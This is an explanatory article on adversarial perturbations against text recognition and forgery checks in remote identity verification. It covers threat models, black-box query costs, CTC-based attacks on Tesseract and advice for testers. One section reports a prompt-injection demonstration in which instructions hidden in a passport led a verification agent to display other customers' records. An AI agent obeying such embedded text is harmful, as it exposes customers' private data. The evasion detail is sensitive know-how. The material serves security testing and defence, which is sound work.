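# Adversarial perturbations against text recognition and visual checks in identity document verification

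## How remote document checks work and what an adversarial perturbation is

Remote identity document verification means checking a passport, identity card or driving licence over the internet, from a photograph, a video or an uploaded file. Banks use it to open accounts, governments to issue digital identities, and websites to confirm a visitor's age. Software does most of the checking. It reads the text on the document and estimates whether the document is genuine. Neural networks, which are models that learn from large numbers of examples, now do much of both tasks.

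An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer while a person still sees the original content. Most research on these perturbations concerns photographs of animals and vehicles, but document checks run on the same kind of software. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 paper on the European Union's digital identity wallet by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), notes that most remote verification systems still extract data by optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters a computer can use. The agencies describe OCR as sensitive to lighting, focus and image distortion, and as a possible way in for attackers.

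### From photograph to decision

A person opening a bank account online may have to show an identity card. Depending on the service, they photograph the card with their phone, film it, or upload an existing file. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, found that 8 of 15 verification operators accepted documents, some as a file and some as a photograph. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, are stricter and require automated services to capture the document live during the session.

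A phone photograph is harder to process than a scan because the card may lie at an angle on a cluttered table, under a lamp that leaves a bright patch on the laminate. The software must first find the card and identify its type. Commercial providers report support for between 3,500 and 6,500 document types, according to *Towards a unified framework for identity documents analysis and recognition* (Bulatov, Bezmaternykh and colleagues, 2022). This is feasible because each type has a fixed layout, or template, with the same emblem, labels and background pattern in the same places on every copy. One common method picks out distinctive points in the photograph and matches them against an index of stored templates. Once it has a match, the software can correct the perspective so that the card becomes a flat rectangle, then cut out the name, birth date and document number from their known positions.

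These steps also resample the image, so a pixel that reaches the text reader is usually a blend of several camera pixels. This makes exact pixel values harder to control.

The service then reads the text on the document. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract, a widely used open-source recogniser, reads text. The program finds blocks of text, splits them into lines, scales each line to a standard size and passes it to a neural network. Older recognisers cut out single characters and classified them one at a time. The newer network processes the whole line and gives a probability for every character in its alphabet, and for a "blank", at each narrow slice. A decoder then looks for the most probable string, merging repeats and dropping blanks, so that slices reading c, a, a, blank, t, t become "cat". Because the network uses context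 along the line, a distortion that changes how it reads two letters in one word may not affect the same two letters in another. A service can also give the image to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about it in text.

Passports and many cards carry some of their data twice. The machine-readable zone (MRZ) is a block of standardised characters that repeats details such as the name, birth date and document number. It also includes check digits, which the issuer calculates from the other characters. If the software misreads one character, the check digits usually won't match. The formula is public, so a forger can calculate valid check digits, which makes them better at detecting accidental errors than forgery. Some documents carry a barcode that serves a similar purpose.

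The software then runs visual authenticity checks, which test whether the image shows signs of forgery, editing, printing or display on a screen. Bulatov and colleagues describe one group of tests that looks for security features the card ought to have, such as fine interlaced line patterns and holograms. Another group checks the image's origin by looking for signs that someone photographed a screen or pasted in part of another picture. These checks lack much of the information a border guard would use. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023) notes that an ordinary colour video does not capture infrared information or how the card feels, and that a still photograph does not show holograms effectively. The software is left to rely largely on fine texture, such as print dots, sensor noise and the edges of letters. Adversarial perturbations alter images at about the same scale, which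 is one reason to expect them to interfere with these checks.

Consistency checks compare two pieces of information that should agree. NIST requires optical systems to compare the printed data with the MRZ or barcode, if the document has one. *Zero-to-One IDV* (2025) describes a conceptual model of an automated verification service that also compares documents with databases of known fraudulent ones. Systems can also check the typeface, since many documents must use a specified font.

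Finally, the service compares the portrait on the card with a selfie or live video of the applicant. Attacks on face matching have a separate literature. ANSSI and BSI list adversarial attacks among its risks and single out insiders with access to the model or its training data. The service combines the results of these checks and accepts the applicant, rejects her, or passes the case to a human reviewer. The text reader's output goes into her customer record, and a wrong birth date stays there if no other check flags it.

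### Presentation and injection

An attacker can put a false image into this process in two ways. In a presentation attack they hold something up to the real camera: a forged card, a printout, or a screen showing a picture of a card. In an injection attack they feed a digital image into the system in place of a real camera capture. Das, C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of attacks on identity documents, count upload forms, hijacked video streams and interfaces between programs among the entry points for injection. (They also mark places further along where an intruder could tamper with scores, logs or the final response. Those are matters of ordinary computer security.)

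A service that accepts uploaded files is vulnerable to much subtler adversarial perturbations than one that controls the camera. With injection, the computed pixel values reach the server intact, and only the server's own cropping, resizing and compression alter them. With presentation, the pattern has to survive a printer or screen, then a lens, room lighting, a sensor and the phone's image processing, which can easily erase a change of a few brightness levels. Song and Shmatikov report that a text perturbation generally had to be so large to survive printing that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy, though they did get one altered word through a printer and scanner.

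Controlling the camera is difficult. NIST requires services to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with their protections removed, and says that live capture and presentation attack detection cannot cover every case. Buyers cannot yet rely on a certificate either. In their 2025 map of European standards, ANSSI and BSI found test standards for presentation and injection attacks on the face video but none for the document video.

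### What makes a perturbation adversarial

An attacker starts with an image x, for which the correct output of the model f is t, and looks for a second image x′ within some distance ε of x that makes the model's output wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, f(x′) ≠ t, while a targeted attack requires a specific wrong output t′ chosen by the attacker, f(x′) = t′.

On an identity card, a specific misreading is usually more useful to an attacker than an arbitrary one. If a birth date is read as a jumble of digits and letters, a format check will probably catch it, and the card will be rejected or sent for manual review. The attacker usually needs one particular plausible date, so every character must be read as planned and the string must have the right length. The two goals are the same for a check that only answers "genuine" or "forged", because the only possible error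 on a forged card is to call it genuine.

An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary forgery in what a person sees. If a card shows the birth year 2009 and a website admits only adults, a forger can repaint the 9 as a 4 so that both people and software read 2004. An adversarial perturbation makes the recogniser output 2004 while a person still clearly sees 2009. A human reviewer who opens the image will therefore catch this attack at a glance, but may well miss a good forgery. An attacker can also combine the two methods by forging the card and then perturbing the image so that the forgery detector passes it. The reviewer then sees the forged card, so human review offers only as much protection as it does against any other forgery.

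How well an attacker can compute x′ depends on what they can see. With white-box access, they have the model's internals and can use standard software to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Song and Shmatikov assume access to the entire pipeline, including the preprocessing and the decoder, which is realistic for open-source software such as Tesseract. A customer of a commercial service has black-box access and sees only outputs, perhaps only "accepted" or "rejected". They can still compute a perturbation on a model they have and hope that it transfers to the service's model.

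*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used measures of a perturbation's size: the largest change to any single pixel (L∞), the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the number of pixels changed (L0). A change can be very small by one measure and large by another. The table compares two changes to an image of 10,000 grey pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

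| Measure | Every pixel changed by 0.02 | Four pixels switched between black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel (L∞) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Total squared change (L2 squared) | 4 | 4 |
| Number of pixels changed (L0) | 10,000 | 4 |

The two have the same total squared change, but one looks like faint grain over the whole picture and the other looks like four specks. The 2016 paper notes that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and on documents the mismatch can mislead a tester. In a small, low-resolution crop, a few dark pixels in the right place turn a 3 into an 8 for both people and machines. This is a tiny perturbation by L0, but it is also forgery, and a test that counts it as an adversarial success has measured the wrong thing. A person has to check that the altered images still read as before.

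### Why small changes add up

The simplest possible authenticity check is linear. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "genuine" and one below zero means "forged". In this example, the image again has 10,000 pixels, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

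An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them together raise it by 2.

Suppose the attacker instead tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to make it brighter or darker. The changes are just as large and the grain looks much the same, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of 10,000 random signs is typically about 100 (the square root of 10,000) away from zero, so the score shifts by about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from aligned changes.

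Suppose the check converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula. It then gives a forged card with a score of −1 a 27% probability of being genuine. The aligned changes raise the score by 2, to +1, which raises the probability to 73%, and the card passes. The random changes typically leave the probability between 26.5% and 27.3%.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The aligned shift is εmn, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels, weights of the same size and the same change per pixel, the aligned shift in the example grows from 2 to 8, while the random one grows only from 0.02 to 0.04. High resolution helps people and forensic software, but it also lets this attacker produce a larger shift.

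Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on perturbed ones. The change per pixel was 0.25, far more than in the toy example, but the images were small and almost purely black and white, and people could still read them easily. In the same paper, a neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. After training with random noise of the same size per pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% in one version of the experiment and 90.4% in another. A supplier's report that its reader copes well with grain is therefore little evidence that it can handle adversarial perturbations.

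The toy example leaves out a trivial limit, which is that some pixels can move in only one direction because white paper cannot get any whiter. More importantly, it ignores the fact that a deep network has no fixed list of weights. The effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so it shifts as the attacker changes the image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that common networks were still close enough to linear for the argument to hold, and a single step computed on that assumption fooled such networks, in one case with a change of 0.007 per pixel. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that it failed. The original image and its perturbed version lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. An attack that recomputes its direction several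 times will therefore probably find failures that a single step misses.

Researchers have not settled why trained networks have such sensitive directions. According to one influential account, networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer on clean images but do not survive small changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that the sensitivity arises because networks store more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that training on adversarial images makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack together. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), linearity lets attackers compute a useful direction, while the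 arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that a network for classifying small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers, assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. Those images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the region that the network classifies as "cat" fills nearly the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as this account predicts. None of these studies used identity documents. Reading dark text on a known background in a fixed template is a much narrower task than recognising animals,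 but whether that makes a system harder to fool would need to be measured on that system.

### Counting the errors

Testers of authenticity checks report two error rates defined in the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine documents that the system rejects as attacks.

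In June 2026, Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models on 560 images of forged cards, printed on plastic, and 136 images of genuine ones. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, accepted 208 of the forgeries and rejected 8 of the genuine cards. Its APCER was therefore 208/560, or 37.14%, and its BPCER 8/136, or 5.88%. The two rates need to be read together, because an operator can lower one at the expense of the other by moving the score at which a card passes. With the threshold set so that GPT-5 accepted only 5% of the forgeries, it rejected 44 of the 136 genuine cards, or 32.35%. The forgeries had no adversarial perturbation, and the researchers had not trained the model for the task.

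For documents, NIST limits each rate to 10% and calls them the document false acceptance rate and the document false rejection rate. No threshold would have brought GPT-5 within both limits on these images, since its two rates were equal at 13.77%. Even a system that met both limits could make many errors. If 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use forged documents, a system exactly at the limits would accept 10 forgers and reject 990 honest applicants.

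When these rates are applied to adversarial perturbations, pooling different attacks can hide a high error rate for one type. Suppose a test set holds 500 plain printouts, of which the system accepts 5, and 60 perturbed images, of which it accepts 45. The overall APCER is 50/560, or 8.9%, which meets the NIST ceiling even though the system accepts 75% of the perturbed images. These rates also do not cover text reading. If the card is genuine and the perturbation changes only the birth date that the software reads, an authenticity check that classifies the card as genuine is correct, and the test records no error. To measure such attacks, a tester needs an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended error, as written down before the test begins.

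## Deciding which attackers to test against

An attack's success rate depends on which attacker the tester assumes. A 17-year-old trying to pass an age check has one card, one phone and perhaps three tries, while an engineer at the software supplier may have a copy of the model. The tester should begin by writing a threat model, a short statement of what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and what they can do to it. NIST (2025) also classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

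For the age check, the statement might describe an applicant who wants the software to read a birth year that makes her an adult. She knows which company supplies the software but has no copy of it. She can upload a file and sees only "accepted" or "rejected", and the service locks her account after three failures. Changing any of these details changes the test. If she has to use a live camera, the tester must print the perturbed image or show it on a screen, then photograph it. If the service never locks accounts, the tester must add attacks that use thousands of rejections to refine the perturbation.

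*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that researchers often treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. Real attackers fall in between, so it helps to specify in numbers how many attempts they get and at what price. The same paper argues that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost. An attacker therefore has little reason to use a perturbation when there is a cheaper way to open the same account.

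### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want the system to read a wrong field value, such as a false birth date or another person's document number. This generally requires a targeted error, which is harder to produce than an untargeted one. If an attack produces each intended character 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce a full nine-character document number only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

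The difficulty also depends on how many wrong values would let the attacker succeed. An applicant born in 2009 is under 18 throughout 2026. If the software misreads the final 9 as any digit from 0 to 7, it will classify her as an adult, so eight of the nine possible wrong digits work for her. A fraudster whose card has to match a stolen record needs one exact value. A tester who counts only one particular year as a success in both cases will understate the risk from the teenager.

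An attacker may instead want a field to be unreadable, so that the service falls back on a weaker check. This is much easier than forcing a particular misreading, because any error will do. What the attacker gains depends on the fallback. If the service asks the applicant to type in the birth date, the attacker can enter the value they want. They don't need a perturbation for this, since a thumb or a patch of glare over the date has the same effect. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes a version that involves no image processing, in which an applicant with an AI-generated document may complain of repeated technical glitches, or ask to switch to another means of communication, to avoid a live check. The tester should test the fallback route as thoroughly as the main one.

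A forger wants the authenticity checks to miss the signs of tampering. Here a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one, and the difficulty comes from having to pass several checks with the same image. A perturbation that hides the traces of a screen from one detector may cause another to detect digital editing. The tester should therefore count a success only when the whole service accepts the card, and should record separately which checks failed.

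Finally, an attacker may want to disrupt the service. They can't alter other people's photographs, but they can submit many of their own. Again, they don't need to cause a particular error. If a service receives 10,000 applications a day and sends 300 to human reviewers, 600 extra unreadable images will triple the reviewers' work. NIST also lists energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume unusual amounts of computing time or power. When testing for disruption, the tester should measure waiting times and staff hours, because the share of images misread is a poor measure of the harm.

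### What the attacker can see

Access to the model's internals helps an attacker most. For a linear check on 10,000 pixels, like the one in the earlier example, the attacker can read off all 10,000 weights. For a deep network, software can calculate every pixel's effect in one pass. An attacker may get this access without an insider's help if the check runs inside a phone app, because the phone then holds a copy of the model.

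Confidence scores are the next most useful to an attacker. An attacker who sees the score can change one pixel, resubmit the image and note the difference. Recovering every weight of the linear check this way takes about 10,000 queries. Practical attacks change many pixels at once and estimate a good direction from far fewer queries. Rounding the score hides the effect of changing a single pixel, but the combined effect of changing thousands may still show.

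If the service returns only "accepted" or "rejected", most small changes to an image don't change the answer. The attacker first has to find the boundary between the two answers, which they can do by blending an accepted image with a rejected one and repeatedly halving the gap. They can then test small changes near the boundary, where the answer is most likely to flip.

Returned text usually helps an attacker least. A recogniser may output the same string for thousands of slightly different images, and the string does not reveal the authenticity score. But for an attacker who wants the system to misread a field, text can be more informative than a bare rejection because it shows which characters have changed. At least one research team has attacked a vision-language model using only the text it returned.

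In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured how many queries an attacker needs when only the model's decision is visible. They attacked a standard classifier of everyday photographs and counted any wrong answer as a success. They also counted how many queries returned the answer the attacker was trying to avoid, which in a document check would be a rejection. The last column of the table applies their counts to a hypothetical service that locks an account after three rejections.

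| Attack | Median queries | Of which rejections | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (L2) | 9,731 | 4,975 | 1,659 |
| Boundary (L2) | 4,555 | 3,843 | 1,281 |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 2,873 | 1,528 | 510 |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1,752 | 953 | 318 |
| HopSkipJump (L∞) | 3,591 | 1,789 | 597 |
| RayS (L∞) | 328 | 244 | 82 |

The first attack of this kind originally needed over 100,000 queries, far more than later ones. None of these figures comes from tests on documents, and making a system misread a whole field as a chosen value would probably take more queries. Still, the method can work outside the laboratory. Debenedetti and colleagues used a variant of RayS to get past a commercial detector of explicit images.

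### Query limits, live capture and withheld scores

A service that withholds scores forces the attacker to work from decisions alone. A limit on attempts then makes each decision expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × price of a query) + (rejected queries × extra price of a rejection).

Suppose each attempt costs $0.10 and each rejection costs another $2, because it uses up a third of a $6 account. RayS then costs 328 × $0.10 + 244 × $2, or about $521, of which $488 comes from rejections.

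Attackers can adapt when rejected queries count more heavily than accepted ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to draw between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer rejections, though one of the new versions needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) let the attacker set the weight of a rejection relative to an acceptance. Their search stays closer to the accepted side of the boundary as that weight increases. When a rejection counts as much as 1,000 acceptances, the usual halving method has a weighted query total about 2.5 times as high as theirs.

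Both papers focus on content moderation, where an accepted upload has almost no consequences for the attacker. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after roughly 5 to 10 violations. An ordinary attack, with half its queries rejected, would get the account banned after about 20 posts. In identity verification, accepted applications also carry a risk for the attacker, because each one creates a customer record with a portrait and a document number. A thousand near-identical records should be easy to spot, but only if the service compares applications across accounts. A per-account limit on attempts does little against someone who can open accounts cheaply.

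Live capture slows the attacker further. At two minutes per photograph, the 328 queries of RayS would take almost 11 hours. Two photographs of the same printout also differ slightly, so a changed verdict may come from the lighting rather than the attacker's latest adjustment, and the attacker would have to repeat many of the measurements.

None of these measures stops an attacker who computes the perturbation elsewhere and submits it once. NIST notes that attackers typically train a substitute model for this purpose. Researchers trained a substitute model and used it to help get past the email filter of Proofpoint, a security company. The buyer of a document check should also ask what the supplier shows its other customers. If a trial account returns exact scores and allows unlimited queries, an attacker can prepare the image with that account.

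### What fraudsters do in practice

The best-documented case is OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of false identity documents. Its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers generated at least 10,000 images between about 2021 and 2024. They could choose driving licences from all fifty US states and passports from about 56 other countries, and make the result look like a scan or a photograph of a card on a table. The site sold packages of up to 1,000. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. A judge later sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

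The technique was a faster form of ordinary forgery. Nazarenko told the journalist Joseph Cox that he began by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, and that a good one could take up to a week. He then made templates, built a website to fill them in automatically and later added generative AI (Cox, 2026, *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*). The price fell to $15 a document. In February 2024 Cox bought a British passport from the site and used it to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, on the first attempt, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. This shows that a plain forgery could be enough, though one success on one exchange doesn't establish a success rate.

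FinCEN issued an alert in November 2024 after banks began reporting more suspected deepfakes. It found that criminals had opened accounts with documents that appeared to be AI-generated, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. The alert also warns that third-party webcam plugins can let a customer carry out an injection attack by showing recorded video in place of a live picture. Banks often caught the false documents when they reviewed the application files a second time. The alert relies largely on reports from banks, so it contains little information about forgeries that nobody noticed.

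Das and colleagues sort forgers by the skill they need. The least skilled photograph a screen or paste new text over old. More skilled forgers copy parts of genuine documents or use AI tools to edit a single field. Das and colleagues rate the skill needed to generate a complete document as low to moderate, because the forger can describe the result in words.

Attackers have also tried to fool the software directly, but with simple methods. NIST reports that ID.me, which verified benefit claimants for US states, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. In a later case, a man used wigs to get false driving licences past the same company's face recognition. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers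 found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

Neither these accounts nor the list of incidents compiled by Das and colleagues includes a publicly documented use of a computed perturbation in identity fraud. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used a model's gradients (its calculated sensitivity to each input) to evade intrusion detection.

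The lack of reported attacks is less reassuring than it sounds. If a perturbation changes a birth date, the service will log what looks like an ordinary reading error, and if it deletes the image, it can never find out otherwise. Price is probably a better explanation for the lack of reports. A fraudster who can get through with a $15 forgery has no reason to spend $521 on queries, and would still need the forgery if the perturbation were meant to hide tampering. That could change if forgery detectors improve, or if someone sells ready-made perturbations, as OnlyFake did with templates.

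Most services should first test against forgers who know nothing about the model, including those who generate whole documents. Next, they should test blurred, cropped and partly covered images, along with the fallback these trigger. After that, they should try perturbations computed on a surrogate model, since an attacker can use them without querying the service. Attacks that learn from repeated queries are worth testing if the service returns scores or does little to limit attempts. A tester who has the model should also run a white-box attack to simulate an insider or an attacker with a leaked copy. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

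### Instructions hidden in a document

Services that give documents to an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, have a separate weakness. In March 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) demonstrated it on a customer-checking system whose agent had access to a database. The researchers embedded written instructions in a passport, and the agent followed them and displayed other customers' records on the verification page. This attack, known as prompt injection, is unrelated to the injection attacks that replace a camera image. The researchers also ran 2,600 automated tests across 13 models to look for instructions that worked often. Bulatov points out in *KYC in the age of LLMs* that the text reader in the demonstration extracted the words correctly. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the attack does not rely on a misreading. Making the reader more robust would not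 help, and a reader that picks up smaller print might even make the attack easier. The protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do after reading a document. Bulatov would go further and keep language models away from raw document text, but he is an executive at a company that sells conventional text recognition.

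## Testing a conventional text recogniser

A conventional text recogniser cannot follow instructions hidden in a passport, so an attacker who wants a false birth date in the customer record has to make the recogniser misread the real one. The difficulty depends on how the recogniser builds a string from an image. Nearly all the evidence comes from printed English and Chinese text, and most of it from attacks with white-box access.

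### From image strip to string

The recogniser receives an image strip containing one line of text, which on a card is usually one field. Tesseract's network, as Song and Shmatikov describe it, shrinks the strip to a third of its width, so a birth date 150 pixels wide becomes 50 slices. For each slice, it outputs 111 probabilities, one for each of 110 characters and one for the blank.

Letters differ in width, so nobody knows in advance which slices belong to which letter. Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced a training method, CTC for short, that avoids the problem by counting every way of spreading a string over the slices. An alignment assigns one character or a blank to each slice. It is valid for a string t if merging repeats and dropping blanks produces t. The probability of t, given the image x, is the sum over all valid alignments a:

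p(t | x) = Σₐ y₁(a₁) × y₂(a₂) × … × y_M(a_M)

Here M is the number of slices, and yᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability of the character aᵢ at slice i. The CTC loss, L = −log p(t | x), is close to zero when the network gives the string t a probability near 1, and it grows as the string becomes less likely. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss for the correct text.

Suppose a passport gives the birth month as JAN, and the strip has only four slices with these invented probabilities:

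| Character | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Three alignments contribute to JAN: J-A-A-N (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.340), J-A-blank-N (0.170) and J-blank-A-N (0.049). Their probabilities add up to 0.559, which gives a loss of 0.58. The same calculation for JUN gives a probability of 0.073 and a loss of 2.62.

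An attacker who wants JUN has to reduce that second loss. If a change to the image swaps the probabilities of A and U in slice 2 alone, the probability of JUN rises to 0.235. But slice 3 still favours A, so the most probable string is JUAN, at 0.340. Any date check will reject JUAN. To raise JUN to 0.559, the attacker must also swap the two probabilities in slice 3.

The merging rule also affects numbers with repeated digits. To read the year 2000, the network must place a blank between adjacent zeros, and a perturbation that removes one of these blanks changes the reading to 200.

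CTC is old but still in use. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) describes a small recogniser trained with it, and *SVTRv2* (2024) reports that a CTC model outperformed newer designs at reading text in photographs.

### Computing a chosen misreading

Song and Shmatikov look for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible, while keeping every pixel within the valid brightness range:

c × L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

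The first term is the CTC loss for t′, the string the attacker wants. It falls as that string becomes more probable. The second term is the squared distance between the two images, which keeps the altered one close to the original. The constant c balances the two terms. With white-box access, software can lower the sum by changing the image in small steps.

The balance between fooling the recogniser and keeping the distortion small can change a test's result dramatically. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) attacked a CTC recogniser on cropped photographs of words, trying to make it read each one as a common word of the same length. In one example, it read IMPORTED as BUSINESS. On one benchmark, a light penalty on distance gave a success rate of 99.9% and an average distance of 3.57. With a penalty 100 times as heavy, the success rate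 against the same recogniser fell to 53.4%, and the average distance of the successful images fell to 0.44. A tester should therefore report success at several sizes of distortion, and a buyer should ask how large a distortion the supplier allowed. When Yuan and colleagues let the software tune the balance itself, the attack succeeded on at least 99.96% of images in all three benchmarks.

Matching a whole string is still harder than changing a photograph's single label. A partly successful attack can produce a useless result, as the JUAN example shows.

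The surrounding text also limits the attack. In Song and Shmatikov's example, a perturbation on the letters "in" that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". An attacker cannot simply cut an altered word out of one document and paste it into another, either.

Yuan and colleagues found that context has limited influence. They trained a recogniser on strings of handwritten digits and examined 100 altered images for each of four kinds of change, such as 24500 read as 29500 (substitution), 294500 (insertion) or 2400 (deletion). In most cases, the alignment shifted only near the altered digit. An attacker who wants to change one digit of a document number may therefore need to alter only a small part of the field.

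### The Tesseract experiments of 2018

Song and Shmatikov chose 120 pairs of English words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence". They rendered the words in 16 fonts (four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic) and tried to make an early release of Tesseract 4 read each word as its opposite. They succeeded with more than 90% of the words in 13 of the fonts. The lowest rate was 79.17%, in regular Courier, while bold Courier reached 96.67%. Tesseract read almost all the unaltered words correctly, so ordinary errors explain few of these misreadings. The choice of words favoured the attack, since the two words in a pair differed by at most four single-letter edits.

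The researchers then altered a full-page email. Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the name Terry as Jerry, and got the rest of the page right. This test resembles an identity check more than the word pairs do. The attacker had to choose a weekday that matched the new date.

Tesseract also misread some altered words after they were printed and scanned. In the example shown, it read "superiority" as "inferiority". The altered image was visibly noisy and about five times as far from the original as a typical altered image in the digital tests. The printed test used a flat sheet on a scanner, which is much easier for the attack than a laminated card in front of a phone.

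None of the altered images fooled the other recognisers the researchers tested. GOCR and the older version of Tesseract first cut the line into single characters. OCRopus uses a network similar to Tesseract's, but it first turns every pixel black or white, which removed almost the whole perturbation. Attackers can also design perturbations for black-and-white text. These results don't prove that a supplier's own recogniser is safe, because the researchers computed the images to fool only Tesseract.

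Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, attacked Tesseract and another open-source reader, EasyOCR, without access to the models, using only the text each returned. They wanted to stop students from copying assignments into chatbots. They measured the character error rate, the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the true text. When they changed each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, the error rate on the attacked lines stayed between about 4% and 7%. At up to 64 steps, a quarter of the range from black to white, the stronger of their two working attacks raised it to between 43% and 50%. The attacks often took thousands of queries and were meant only to cause errors. Making a reader return a chosen date under the same conditions would presumably be harder.

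### Perturbations disguised as watermarks

Adversarial noise is easier to see on white paper than in a photograph. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) therefore confined their changes to places where a reader expects marks, either inside a watermark or along the edges of letters, where they look like poor printing. They tested the attack on a CTC recogniser for Chinese, using 158 lines of text and trying to replace one character in the output for each line. The table shows how often they succeeded before and after heavy JPEG compression.

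| Where the pixels could change | Read as the chosen text | Misread in any way | Read as the chosen text after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 92.4% | 93.7% | 38.6% |
| Edges of the letters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Inside a watermark shape | 60.8% | 61.4% | 46.2% |
| Inside a visible grey watermark | 55.1% | 71.5% | 22.8% |
| Plain grey watermark, no perturbation | not reported | 37.9% | not reported |

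On its own, the plain watermark in the last row made the recogniser misread more than a third of the lines. A tester who counted every misreading as an adversarial success would credit the computed perturbation with errors that a plain mark also causes. The 55.1% is much better evidence, because a plain mark is unlikely to produce the chosen character by chance.

Compression weakened all the attacks, especially the unconfined one. A 3 × 3 median filter cut the rate at which the recogniser returned the attacker's chosen reading to below 3%, but it blurred the text so badly that the recogniser misread at least 95% of the lines. A service that filtered its images this way would get fewer false dates but more unreadable ones, so it would send more applicants to its fallback route.

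Chen and Xu also altered an image of a driving licence. The licence number was NHL12506717, and the recogniser read it as NAL12505717. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an attack on an identity field, but it is a single example.

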